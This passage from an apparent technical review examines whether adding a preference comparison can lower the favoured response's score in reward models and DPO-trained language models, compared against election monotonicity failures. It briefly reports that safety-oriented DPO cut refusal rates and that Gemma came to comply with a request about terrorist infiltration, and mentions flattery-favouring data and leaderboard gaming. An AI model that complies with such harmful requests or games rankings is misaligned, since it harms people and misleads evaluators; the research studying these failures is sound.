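|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gradient step | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.15 | *a* |
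| After the gradient step | −0.195 | −0.39 | −0.15 | *c* |
| Fitted to three wins for *a* | −0.35 | −0.71 | −0.47 | *a* |
| Fitted to four wins for *a* | −0.57 | −1.14 | −0.51 | *c* |

Item *a* gains on one rival but loses to another, as can happen in an instant-runoff election. A judge who liked *a* best would have done better by giving no judgment, as in a no-show failure. Fageot and colleagues worry that people who notice such effects will withdraw honest judgments or start reporting tactically.

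### What a comparison can and can't do

Bareilles and colleagues prove that, for models with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, adding a comparison in which *a* beats *b* can't raise *b*'s score relative to *a*'s. They call this property global pairwise monotonicity. The result covers linear models with the Bradley–Terry loss and a penalty on large weights.

The old weights were the best fit to the old data, so the new weights can't fit that data any better. But the new weights are the best fit to the old data and the new comparison together, so they must fit the new comparison at least as well as the old weights did. The loss on that comparison depends only on the gap between *a* and *b* and falls as the gap grows, which means the gap can't shrink. Convexity ensures that there is a single best fit, which training can find.

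In the table, *a*'s lead over *b* grows from 0.10 to 0.195 and from 0.35 to 0.57, so only a third response could take first place from *a*. A reversal therefore needs at least three options, as it does under IRV.

Whether *a*'s own score rises depends on how much the features of *a* and *b* overlap. Write *a*·*b* for the sum of the products of their matching features. The score of *a* is the weights multiplied by *a*'s features in this way, and a gradient step moves the weights in the direction *a* − *b*. The step therefore changes the scores by a positive number times

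- *a*·*a* − *a*·*b* for *a*
- *a*·*b* − *b*·*b* for *b*

So *a* rises only if *a*·*a* is larger than *a*·*b*, which is the condition Bareilles and colleagues give. In the example, *a*·*a* is 1 and *a*·*b* is 2, so *a* falls. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the squared distance between *a* and *b*, which is never negative, so the pairwise guarantee holds for a single step.

A developer could rescale all feature lists to the same geometric length. Then *a*·*b* can never exceed *a*·*a*, so a gradient step that rewards *a* for beating *b* can't lower *a*'s score. But a third response can still rise by more. Suppose *a* = (1, 0) is a compromise between two extremes, *b* = (0.8, 0.6) and *c* = (0.8, −0.6), all of length 1. When *a* beats *b*, *c* gains 0.52 points for every 0.2 that *a* gains. With weights of 1 and −0.3, *a* leads *c* by 1.00 to 0.98, and a step of size 0.2 puts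 *c* ahead by 1.022 to 1.016.

If we treat the three responses as points on a map, *a*'s score falls relative to *c*'s whenever the angle at *a* between the lines to *b* and *c* is more than 90 degrees. When every item has a separate score, all these angles are 60 degrees, so this never happens.

### Embeddings that keep the guarantee

Those conditions apply to one gradient step. When a developer refits the model, the effect on *a*'s score also depends on the earlier comparisons. Fageot and colleagues call an embedding "good" if adding a comparison that favors *a* never lowers *a*'s score, whatever the earlier comparisons were.

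With two items, an embedding is good if *a*·*b* is no larger than either *a*·*a* or *b*·*b*. If one item's feature vector is twice as long as the other's, the two vectors must point at least 60 degrees apart. With a single feature, the embedding is good only if the feature takes at most one positive value, one negative value and zero, so a word count fails if two responses differ in length.

Larger embeddings are hard to check directly, so Fageot and colleagues offer a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary. The test adds a positive amount to the diagonal of the table of overlaps between all pairs of items, then inverts the resulting matrix. If, for any positive amount added, the inverse has no positive entries off the diagonal and each of its rows has a positive sum, they call the embedding a "diffusion" embedding and prove that it is good.

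Diffusion embeddings take their name from the heat analogy for separate scores. Their shared features act as more links along which heat can spread. Fageot and colleagues prove only that *a*'s own score can't fall, but the earlier argument about the item that rises most still applies, so *a* can't lose first place either.

Categories are the main example of shared features. Suppose each video belongs to one channel, and its score is the channel's score plus an adjustment of its own. If *a* beats a video from another channel, the result pushes up both *a*'s adjustment and its channel's score. Other videos on the channel may benefit, but never more than *a* does. A new video from a popular channel starts with a high score before anyone has compared it, so a model can generalize and still be monotonic.

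In simulations with 20 items, Fageot and colleagues found that using the categories greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed to reach a given accuracy. They generated the data from a model with the same structure, which favors their method.

The guarantee can fail if the items also have a second set of categories, such as topics. In one of the paper's examples, the first three of five items share a category in one set, and the last three share a category in the other. The guarantee holds with either set alone. With both sets, after certain earlier comparisons, judging the second item better than the third lowers the second item's score. The features of real responses overlap in far more complicated ways.

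### How often random embeddings are good

To see how demanding the condition is, Fageot and colleagues drew features at random from a bell curve, for 2 to 15 items and 1 to 15 features. Embeddings were much less likely to be good when there were many items per feature than when there were many features per item.

They then added an identity block, which gives each item one extra feature that no other item has. This made good embeddings notably more common. They also prove that, for any particular set of earlier comparisons, the guarantee holds again if these private features are large enough relative to the shared ones. Large private features probably weaken generalization, because a comparison then mostly affects the two items in it.

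The simplest cases can be calculated exactly from the conditions above:

| Random features | Two items: chance that the embedding is good | Three items: chance that *c* gains on *a* in one gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% |
| 5 | 92% | 13% |
| 10 | 99% | 5% |

More features help because random lists of many features tend to be nearly perpendicular, which keeps the overlaps small. But every pair of items has to pass the test. Fifteen items make 105 pairs, and even with ten features, about one pair would fail on average.

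The share of good embeddings measures how often a guarantee holds, not how often comparisons backfire. An embedding fails if a comparison can backfire for just one pair of items and one set of earlier comparisons, just as one set of changed ballots is enough for an election to fail. The last column is closer to a frequency, but the winner changes only if *c* is also just behind *a*. Neither column estimates the failure rate of real reward models, which have thousands of features that are far from random and can score an unlimited number of responses.

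### Overruling a unanimous preference

Linear reward models can also fail without anyone adding a comparison. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, can score one response above another even when every voter prefers the second. This can happen even if every voter ranks all the responses and each voter's ranking fits some linear model exactly. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but say the result still holds with the correct one.

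Hollender and Kraiczy use a single voter to explain the problem. To put numbers on their example, suppose the voter gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second 1. The responses are *p* = (1, 0), *q* = (−0.1, 0.1) and *r* = (0, 0), so the voter scores them 0.5, 0.05 and 0. If the model's weights must have a length of 1, the best Bradley–Terry fit is about (0.998, 0.055), which gives *q* a score of −0.09, below *r*. The model reduces its loss more by widening *p*'s large lead over the others than by putting *q* and *r* in the right order. With several voters, this can happen without an explicit limit on the weights, because disagreement between the voters keeps the weights small.

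Ge and colleagues show that these models can also contradict majority preferences. The fitted model may do so even when a different linear model could produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of responses.

Neither defect is a monotonicity failure, and a method can have one problem without the other. IRV isn't monotonic, but it never elects a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same rival, because that candidate gets no first preferences while the rival is still in the contest. Separate Bradley–Terry scores are monotonic but can overrule a majority, as in the example where red beat blue. We therefore can't use the rate of one defect to estimate the rate of another.

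### Remedies and measurements

Ge and colleagues propose replacing the loss with a voting rule. The Copeland score of a response is the number of others it would beat head to head. Their rule fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those a linear model could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. The rule also respects majority preferences where a linear model can satisfy them all. It has what they call winner monotonicity, meaning that if a voter moves the first-placed response up their own ranking, that response stays first.

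This is further evidence that shared features don't make monotonicity failures inevitable. But the result covers changes to rankings of a fixed list of responses, not added comparisons. It also assumes that a linear model could reproduce each voter's ranking.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data. They prove that a linear model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and all have the same length, provided at least two voters differ. Covering the directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths vary. Even when all these conditions hold, the model can still go against majority preferences. Unanimity can also fail with more flexible models, such as polynomial scores and small neural networks with one hidden layer.

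Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often these defects occur in practice. Their data came from groups of five people who each ranked four AI-written statements about a question. They pooled 500 questions, represented each of the 2,000 statements by up to 768 features, and fitted a single linear model to all of them.

They compared the usual Bradley–Terry fit with their own method, which adds a private adjustment to each statement's linear score. The method looks for weights and adjustments that together match the voters' preferences, while keeping the adjustments small and penalizing the linear part for comparisons it gets wrong. The adjustments resemble the private features that help to restore monotonicity, but the developer has to discard them afterwards because a new response has no adjustment. The table shows how often the remaining linear scores reversed the voters' preference.

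| Features | All majority preferences: Bradley–Terry | All majority preferences: new method | Unanimous preferences: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous preferences: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 250 | 23.9% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

With all 768 features, the new method nearly eliminates the reversals. With fewer features, it lowers the overall reversal rate but reverses more unanimous preferences than Bradley–Terry does. These rates may make the new method look better than it is. Nasipuri and colleagues measured them on the same pairs they had used for fitting, so the rates don't show how either model would rank new responses. The researchers also stopped the Bradley–Terry fit after at most 100 rounds of optimization, which may have left some avoidable errors in that model.

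More features per item helped here, as they did with random embeddings. But *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) points out that more features can also expose conflicts between preferences. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer the first of three responses to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. Fitting any one of these preferences requires a score gap of 0.69, but the three gaps must add up to zero, so no set of scores can fit all three. A model with few features may not distinguish the responses well enough for this conflict to appear.

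In tests on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes and sushi, Dong and colleagues often found that models with an intermediate number of features fit best. This pattern probably comes from how they fitted the models, because a model with extra features can always fit the same data equally well by giving those features no weight.

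## Language models trained on preference pairs

A linear reward model scores each response on fixed features. When a developer trains a whole language model on comparisons, the features change along with the weights, so the guarantees for linear models no longer apply. Many researchers have found that the model becomes less likely to produce the preferred response during this training.

### Six Llama models

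Bareilles and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train six versions of Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta. They trained a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and an instruct model, which had already learned to follow instructions, at each of three sizes (about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters). The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a public data set of responses that an AI model had rated.

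At each training step, the researchers recorded how much the scores of the chosen and rejected responses changed. DPO scores a response by how likely the model being trained is to produce it, relative to a fixed reference model, so a lower score means a lower probability. Either score could move in either direction, whereas monotonic steps would never lower the chosen response's score or raise the rejected one's. The base models seemed to behave better than the instruct models, but the researchers call this pattern "far from robust".

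The paper plots these changes and shows that a chosen response's score can fall, but it does not give an overall failure rate. A training step usually combines several comparisons, so other comparisons in the same step may have caused some of the falls.

### Earlier findings

Pal and coauthors described the problem in early 2024. According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), they showed that DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses, especially when the preferred and rejected responses are similar. Others soon observed the same effect, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven studies on it.

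Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It occurs when training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log probability of the preferred responses. In their simplest experiment, a model used a single token (a word or part of a word) to say whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained each model to give the preferred answer, then applied DPO to a single comparison. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

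| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% to 27% | Variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | Variants of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 99% to 77% | Variants of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | Variants of No, but also Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | Variants of Yes |
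| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | Variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

Language models treat "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" after a space as different tokens, so some of these falls mainly changed the spelling of the answer. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The catastrophic cases in the table all involve two answers with similar meanings. After the initial training, the probabilities of most preferred tokens had little room to rise, but the researchers found similar results without that training.

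They then tried to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, they generated two responses and marked a refusal as better than a response that complied. But after DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, with similar drops on new requests. For more than 70 percent of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the models were learning to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring No to Never. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites a case in which Gemma at first refused to explain how terrorists could infiltrate a government agency but could comply after training.

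### Why both probabilities can fall

The DPO loss depends on how likely the chosen response is relative to the rejected one, not on how likely either is by itself. Suppose each has a probability of 40 percent under the reference model, and training lowers the chosen response to 20 percent and the rejected one to 2 percent. With a common setting (β = 0.1), the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 because the chosen response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, even though the combined probability of all other responses has risen from 20 to 78 percent.

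*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can reduce the loss by pushing the rejected response's probability toward zero, whatever happens to the chosen response's probability. Because the loss uses logarithms, cutting the rejected response's probability from 10 to 1 percent lowers the loss as much as raising the chosen response's from 10 to 100 percent.

A falling probability is therefore not always a problem. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has an overall probability below 10⁻⁶⁰, so the model would almost never produce that exact text anyway. It matters more which other responses gain probability. DPO has often made models better at following instructions, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often benign in such settings.

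A fall in a preferred response's probability can also correct an overestimate. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step raises a response's probability if the response actually wins comparisons more often than the model predicts. If people prefer a response 70 percent of the time but the model predicts 90 percent, the response's probability should fall, even though it usually wins.

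### When a step lowers the chosen response

Bareilles and colleagues' condition for a single gradient step also applies to neural networks, with gradients in place of features. The gradient of a response's score, *g*(*a*) or *g*(*b*), is the direction of parameter change that raises that score fastest. A small step on "*a* is better than *b*" moves the parameters along *g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*), the gradient of the gap between the two scores, so *a*'s own score rises only if *g*(*a*)·*g*(*a*) is larger than *g*(*a*)·*g*(*b*).

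Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive the same condition for DPO in terms of two quantities. The first, ρ, is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The second, *R*, is the length of the rejected response's gradient divided by that of the chosen one. The chosen response loses probability if ρ × *R* is greater than 1. For example, it does so if ρ is 0.8 and *R* is 1.5, because the product is 1.2. Chen and colleagues found that ρ is typically positive, so training against the rejected response tends to lower the chosen one's probability too.

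Razin and colleagues devised a test that needs less compute and no gradients. They add up the model's internal embeddings across the tokens of each response, which gives one list of numbers for *a* and one for *b*, and compute *a*·*b* − *a*·*a*. This is the linear condition with the sign reversed, so a high value suggests that *a* will fall.

To check this, they ranked UltraFeedback comparisons by this value and trained models on sets of 512 from different parts of the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher values and gained probability in the sets with the lowest values. The number of edits between the two responses did not predict these losses, although Pal and coauthors had suggested that a small number was a warning sign. In many of the comparisons with high values, the rejected response was longer than the preferred one, probably because longer responses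 have more embeddings to add up. How often preferred responses lose probability therefore depends heavily on which pairs a developer collects.

### How a third response gains

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 100 percent, so if the chosen response *a* and the rejected response *b* both become less likely, some other response must become more likely. A training step moves the model toward whatever distinguishes *a* from *b*, and a third response with more of this quality can gain more probability than *a* does.

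Suppose No and Never differ only in how negative they are. No has a negativity of 1, Never of 2 and Yes of −1. Training the model to prefer No to Never lowers the weight on negativity. Lowering that weight by 1 multiplies the probability of No by *e*⁻¹, that of Never by *e*⁻² and that of Yes by *e*, before the model rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

| Weight on negativity | No | Never | Yes | No relative to Never |
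|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85% | 5% | 10% | 17 times as likely |
| Lowered by 1 | 53% | 1% | 46% | 46 times as likely |
| Lowered by 1.5 | 30% | 0.4% | 70% | 76 times as likely |

The model fits the comparison better in each row, but its most likely answer changes from No to Yes, even though no comparison included Yes. Razin and colleagues prove that one-token answers follow the same pattern. The tokens that gain most are those whose output vectors best match the difference between the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens.

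Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found a more extreme case with a different loss, which scores a response by its average log probability per token and has no reference model. They trained Llama-2-7B on ranked lists of four responses about driving. The model ranked the right response first on 99.5 percent of 600 new lists, but when it generated text, it almost always repeated a meaningless token, "textt".

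They traced the collapse to a shift in the model's internal state that was nearly the same for chosen and rejected responses. In four runs that collapsed, this shift alone lowered the log probabilities of both responses by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7 on average. A fall of 15 divides a probability by more than three million. Because the loss depends only on differences between scores, training did little to limit the shift.

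With this loss, 14 of 17 base models collapsed. Standard DPO models developed a similar shift but did not collapse, even after three times the usual training. Li and colleagues don't consider falling probabilities harmful in themselves, but across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, they found that the better a model ranked new responses, the less often two independent reward models scored its writing above the original model's.

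### Adding a comparison and training again

A developer could also train a model fully, add one comparison and retrain it. In linear models with a convex loss, the preferred response's score can't fall relative to the other's. A neural network's loss can have many minima, so retraining might produce a quite different model.

Bareilles and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result, which they call local pairwise monotonicity. It starts from a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction. The developer adds "*a* is better than *b*" with a very small weight, and the parameters settle at a new minimum nearby. As long as some change in the parameters could affect the gap between *a* and *b*, the gap widens. The change in the gap is approximately

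weight × (1 − P(*a* beats *b*)) × *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*

Here *g* is the gradient of the gap, and *H* is the matrix that describes how the loss curves. The last factor is positive because the loss curves upward in every direction. The change in *a*'s own score has *g*(*a*) in place of the first *g*, and it can be negative.

The researchers also give a condition that would protect *a*'s own score, but it involves a matrix with a row for every possible response. They consider it "highly unlikely" that any method for training language models on comparisons has this property, even for small changes. The same goes for the probability of *a*, which is certain to rise only if *a* gains on every other response.

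The theorem covers DPO but not every similar method. A variant called IPO pulls the gap toward a fixed target, so adding a comparison in favor of *a* can shrink a lead that is larger than the target. The theorem's assumptions are also idealized, since developers often stop training before the model reaches a minimum, and the loss of a large network can be flat in some directions. The assumption that the added comparison has a small weight is more realistic, because a single comparison is a tiny part of a large data set.

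### Lower scores and changed answers

A fall in the chosen response's score after one training step may be temporary, and so may an early gain. *ACPO* (2026) tracked DPO in models that process both images and text. The chosen response's score rose at first, then dropped markedly after step 1,000. Checks before and after that point would give opposite impressions of how training affects the score.

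Likelihood displacement is measured before and after a whole training run, whereas a monotonicity failure in an election is measured with and without a change in support. Suppose the probability of a chosen response falls from 10 to 6 percent during training, but would have fallen to 4 percent without the comparison in its favor. The comparison helped the response even though its probability fell. Detecting this would require training two models on data that differ only in that comparison. The one-token experiments by Razin and colleagues come close, because their DPO data contained only one comparison.

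A retrained model may behave exactly as before even if its score for *a* is lower. Only differences between reward-model scores matter, so a drop in one score means little unless other scores drop less. A response can also become less probable and still be the model's most likely answer.

A monotonicity failure in an election changes who wins, so the closest equivalent in a language model is a change in its final answer. This probably happened when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", because "No" ended up with a probability of 1 percent and could hardly have remained the most likely token. The drop in refusal rates also involved different answers, but those models had trained on many comparisons, and the experiment doesn't show whether any single comparison backfired.

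### Preventing the falls

Developers can leave out the comparisons most likely to cause problems. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of their safety comparisons with the lowest similarity values, adjusted for length, and the refusal rates no longer dropped. Keeping up to 15 percent worked about as well, but keeping more made the rates fall again, so filtering means discarding at least 85 percent of the judgments. Adding a term to the loss that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented the drop, but it increased refusals less than filtering did.

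Chen and colleagues instead change how strongly each response affects the training step. DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal force. In the example where ρ is 0.8 and *R* is 1.5, the upward push must be between 1.2 and 1.875 times as strong as the downward one for the chosen response's probability to rise and the rejected one's to fall. If it is weaker, both probabilities fall, and if it is stronger, both rise. With their method, reward calibration, they aim for a ratio equal to *R*, here 1.5.

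On Mistral-7B, the correction raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. However, almost all of the gain came from three benchmarks, and on two of those the uncorrected model had scored about as well as random guessing. Most of the other methods tested on Mistral-7B already worked well, and their averages changed by less than half a point. The correction seems most useful when training has gone badly.

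Other remedies target particular parts of training. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply, and adds a loss term that keeps the chosen response's probability roughly steady under DPO. *ACPO* applies most of the training pressure to the rejected response. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* looks for changes to the model that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

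Keeping chosen responses steady on average doesn't guarantee that every comparison helps the response it favors. Raising the chosen response's score can conflict with widening its lead over the rejected one. In the jargon example from Fageot and colleagues, *b*'s score is always twice *a*'s, so raising *a*'s score reduces its lead over *b*. Bareilles and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover losses that depend on the probability of a single response, such as the one Pal and coauthors proposed as a remedy.

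### Estimating the effect of one comparison

Retraining a large model once for every comparison would take a great deal of compute. Influence functions approximate the result by estimating how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The theorem on local pairwise monotonicity covers the same kind of small change.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to reward models based on Llama-3-8B, each trained on 15,000 comparisons. They estimated how each comparison affected the model's loss on a separate set of carefully chosen comparisons. This helped them find verdicts that they had deliberately reversed to favor longer or more flattering responses. Human annotators judged that 47 of 100 comparisons the method flagged in the original data had the wrong verdict.

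These estimates show whether a comparison makes the reward model more or less accurate overall, not whether it raises the score of the response it favors. An incorrect verdict can raise that score and still make the model less accurate. The same formula works for any single number the model produces, so a researcher could use it to estimate a comparison's effect on the chosen response's score, or on its lead over a third response.

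Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, checked such estimates by retraining a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, using about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries. Removing the 10 percent of comparisons that seemed most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5 percent, which was not statistically significant with 1,000 test comparisons. Removing one comparison would presumably have a far smaller effect. A simpler estimate based on gradients alone largely agreed with the first method on which comparisons were most harmful, but hardly at all on which were most helpful, so estimates for individual comparisons need caution.

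Chance differences between training runs make small effects even harder to detect. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained independently on the same data. The variance of the scores they gave to the same response ranged from 3 to 14, or a standard deviation of about 1.7 to 3.7. A score gap of 2 between two responses corresponds to an 88 percent chance that the higher-scored one is preferred. Some of this variation may be harmless, because one model may score everything higher than another.

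Average results can be much more stable. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports training with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. The standard deviation of the overall benchmark score was only about 0.003 for the language models and about 0.011 for the reward models, but on a test of subtle preferences it was 0.072 for the reward models. Officials who recount the same ballots under the same rules should get the same winner, whereas a reward model retrained on the same data may rank two similar responses differently. A researcher who adds one comparison and sees a response lose its lead would have to repeat the training with several seeds, with and without that comparison, to know whether the comparison was responsible.

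## Whether the election rate carries over to learned models

None of the language-model experiments described so far retrained a model with and without a single comparison enough times to estimate a failure rate. Failure rates are available for elections, mostly between 1 and 4 percent for each type of failure, and a developer might use one as a first estimate for a model. Whether that makes sense depends on what the election rates measure.

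### What each figure counts

In the rows on learned models, *a* is the response that wins the added comparison and *b* is the one that loses it.

| Rule | Input changed or added | Event counted | Denominator | Size of the change | Rate or theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STV, Scotland | Winner moved up on chosen ballots | Winner loses | 1,079 elections | From 1 ballot to several hundred | 2.1% |
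| STV, Scotland | Chosen ballots removed | Those voters get a result they prefer | 1,079 elections | 1 ballot or more | 3.6% |
| STV, Scotland | Identical ballots added | Candidate ranked last on them wins | 1,100 elections | From 1 ballot to over 1,000 | 9.0% |
| IRV, United States | Winner moved up on chosen ballots | Winner loses | Elections that went past the first round | Hundreds or thousands of ballots | 2.2% |
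| Separate Bradley–Terry scores | Comparison won by *a* | *a* loses ground to any rival | All data sets | Any number of comparisons | Never (theorem) |
| Linear reward model | Comparison won by *a* | *a* loses ground to *b* | All data sets | Any number of comparisons | Never (theorem) |
| Linear reward model, five random features | Comparison won by *a* | A third response gains on *a* | Random sets of three responses | One gradient step | 13% |
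| Language model trained with DPO | Comparison won by *a* | *a* loses ground to *b* | Models at a suitable minimum of the loss | One comparison with a tiny weight | Never (theorem) |
| Language model trained with DPO | Comparison won by *a* | *a* stops being the top response | Prompts | One comparison | Unknown |

A developer would most like to know the last figure, but the election rates differ from it in every column, and the theorems about language models concern a different event.

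### The case for transfer

Elections and preference training both combine real people's judgments, and real preferences are more orderly than random ones. Most voters who like one left-wing candidate also like another, and most people who dislike a rude answer dislike rudeness on any topic. Random models of voting leave out this order, which is one reason they predict more monotonicity failures than researchers find. Scotland has had far fewer failures under STV than the system's worst cases would suggest.

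Other flaws in voting rules follow the same pattern. IRV can elect the weakest of three candidates, for example, but McCune and Wilson found that it seldom does.

Many of the proofs that preference training can misbehave also rely on worst cases, which may be rare in real data. Hollender and Kraiczy need eight responses at carefully calculated positions, two of them almost identical, to make polynomial scores of degree 2 overrule a unanimous preference. For degree 10 they need 112.

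The closest published argument is in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, where Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice when it violates almost all the basic principles of voting theory. Their answer, as Dong and colleagues summarize it, is that RLHF respects majority preferences if only one person judges each pair of responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* also finds that disagreement among users alone doesn't usually make RLHF break down. If the responses people judge are typical of what the model produced before RLHF, the trained model can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible one.

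Neither result covers the effect of adding a comparison. A model can be useful on average and still demote a response after someone praises it, just as a ward can elect a representative council in a count with an upward monotonicity failure. These papers argue generally that worst cases mislead, but neither estimates how often these reversals occur.

Elections and linear reward models are also alike in that a leader that gains support can lose its place only to a strong third option. Under IRV, that option must be able to beat the leader head to head. In a linear model, it must be close behind the leader and gain more from the comparison than the leader does.

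### The same voters under a different rule

The failure rate depends on the voting rule as well as the voters, so orderly preferences aren't enough to determine whether the election rate carries over to learned models. In the invented election of 29 voters, the five switches that make A lose under IRV put A first under Bradley–Terry. If Scottish officials counted the same ballots with a version of the Borda count, the rate of upward failures would fall from 2.1 percent to zero.

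Under STV, failures come from the order in which candidates drop out and from the size and timing of surpluses. Moving a few ballots usually doesn't change who wins, but if it changes who drops out, all of that candidate's votes move at once. In a reward model, failures come from shared parameters, through which each comparison slightly shifts almost every score.

Monotonicity failures have different causes in elections and in learned models, so whatever keeps them rare in elections may not keep them rare in models. Short ballots probably help in Scotland by limiting vote transfers, but reward models don't transfer votes. Their failures depend on how the features of the responses overlap, which can't be learned from election data.

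Hollender and Kraiczy point out that a developer can influence the comparisons through curation and sampling, whereas election officials have to count whatever ballots arrive. A model's failure rate therefore depends partly on the developer's choices, and two developers who start with the same annotators could get different rates.

An AI model, rather than people, rated the responses in UltraFeedback, a data set used in several of the experiments on language models. Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. The Scottish evidence on how neighbors' preferences relate to one another has little bearing on how often two such principles conflict.

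### Elections, comparisons and prompts

The Scottish rate is a share of elections. For a learned model, the rate could be a share of comparisons, prompts or whole models, and the choice can change it greatly. Suppose that each comparison has a 1 in 10,000 chance, independently of the others, of making the response it favors lose first place. The failure rate per comparison is then 0.01 percent, but a model trained on 15,000 comparisons has a 78 percent chance of at least one failure.

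Dai and Fleisig treat each combination of a prompt and a response as a single alternative, because RLHF aims to produce a reward model that can score any of them. On this view, the whole reward model is one very large election. Each prompt could instead be treated as its own election, since its responses compete with one another, but real elections are separate in a way that prompts are not. A voter in Perth can't affect a count in Glasgow, whereas a comparison between two poems may change how a reward model scores medical advice.

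Checking only the prompt in the new comparison would therefore miss some of the effects. If a response to a different prompt loses its lead, that could matter just as much to users, even though it isn't a monotonicity failure, since nobody expressed more support for that response.

### Chosen changes and typical ones

McCune and Graham-Squire searched for any change that would backfire, while a developer usually wants to know the effect of ordinary new data. The two can differ greatly. For example, the Perth City South by-election counts as an upward failure because Coates would have lost after winning over 151 voters who had listed only Leitch.

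If the new supporters had instead come at random from both of Coates's rivals, the chance that gains of any size would make Coates lose would be far below one in a million. Coates would lose only if at least 151 more of them came from Leitch than from Barrett. The two rivals had similar totals, so of 500 random switchers, about 260 would come from Leitch and 240 from Barrett. Once 600 had switched, Coates would beat either rival wherever they came from. Real gains would probably be even less likely to make Coates lose, because 619 of Barrett's voters ranked Coates next and only 96 of Leitch's did.

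The search rate can therefore greatly overstate the risk that typical added support will backfire. The same caution applies to leaderboards. Huang and colleagues changed the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena by dropping two votes, but they chose the most influential ones.

In language models, however, researchers have seen preferred responses lose probability during ordinary training, without having to search for harmful comparisons. A response can lose probability and still rank first, but these results give some reason to think that typical data can backfire in language models more often than typical support does in elections.

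### Near-ties and unlimited options

Among Scottish elections with a three-way near-tie, 30.2 percent had a monotonicity failure, compared with 5.8 percent of all multi-seat elections. If competing responses are usually close, the overall election rate is the wrong starting point, even if we accept the comparison with elections.

Responses are often close in quality, because a developer may sample several from the same model and many requests have no single best answer. Huang and colleagues note that common topics on Chatbot Arena include poetry and movie recommendations, where differences between the best models may mean little. When they looked for rankings that a few votes could reverse, they started with the models with the closest scores, because those were the most likely to switch places.

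Near-ties at the top are more common when there are more options. If the scores of possible responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average gap between the best and second-best response is 0.85 with three responses, 0.54 with ten and 0.36 with a hundred. A typical Scottish ward has six to eight candidates, most of whom have no chance of coming first. A language model can produce unlimited variations on its best answer, some differing by only a word.

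Adding similar options can also change the winner, even without any new support. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda-like methods, including the usual RLHF loss, are open to these clone effects. Huang and colleagues cite a related trick on leaderboards that rank models by their average win rate. A developer can raise a favored model's rank by entering many slightly weaker models, because the favored model then collects wins against them.

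Dong and colleagues cite a theoretical result that some majority preferences become almost certain to form a cycle as the number of annotators grows. If so, large data sets might lack the orderly majority preferences that help elections. But in Scotland, where thousands of people vote in a typical ward, a clear set of majority winners was missing in only 18 of 1,049 elections. Such cycles seem more likely to come from an unlimited number of responses than from a large number of people.

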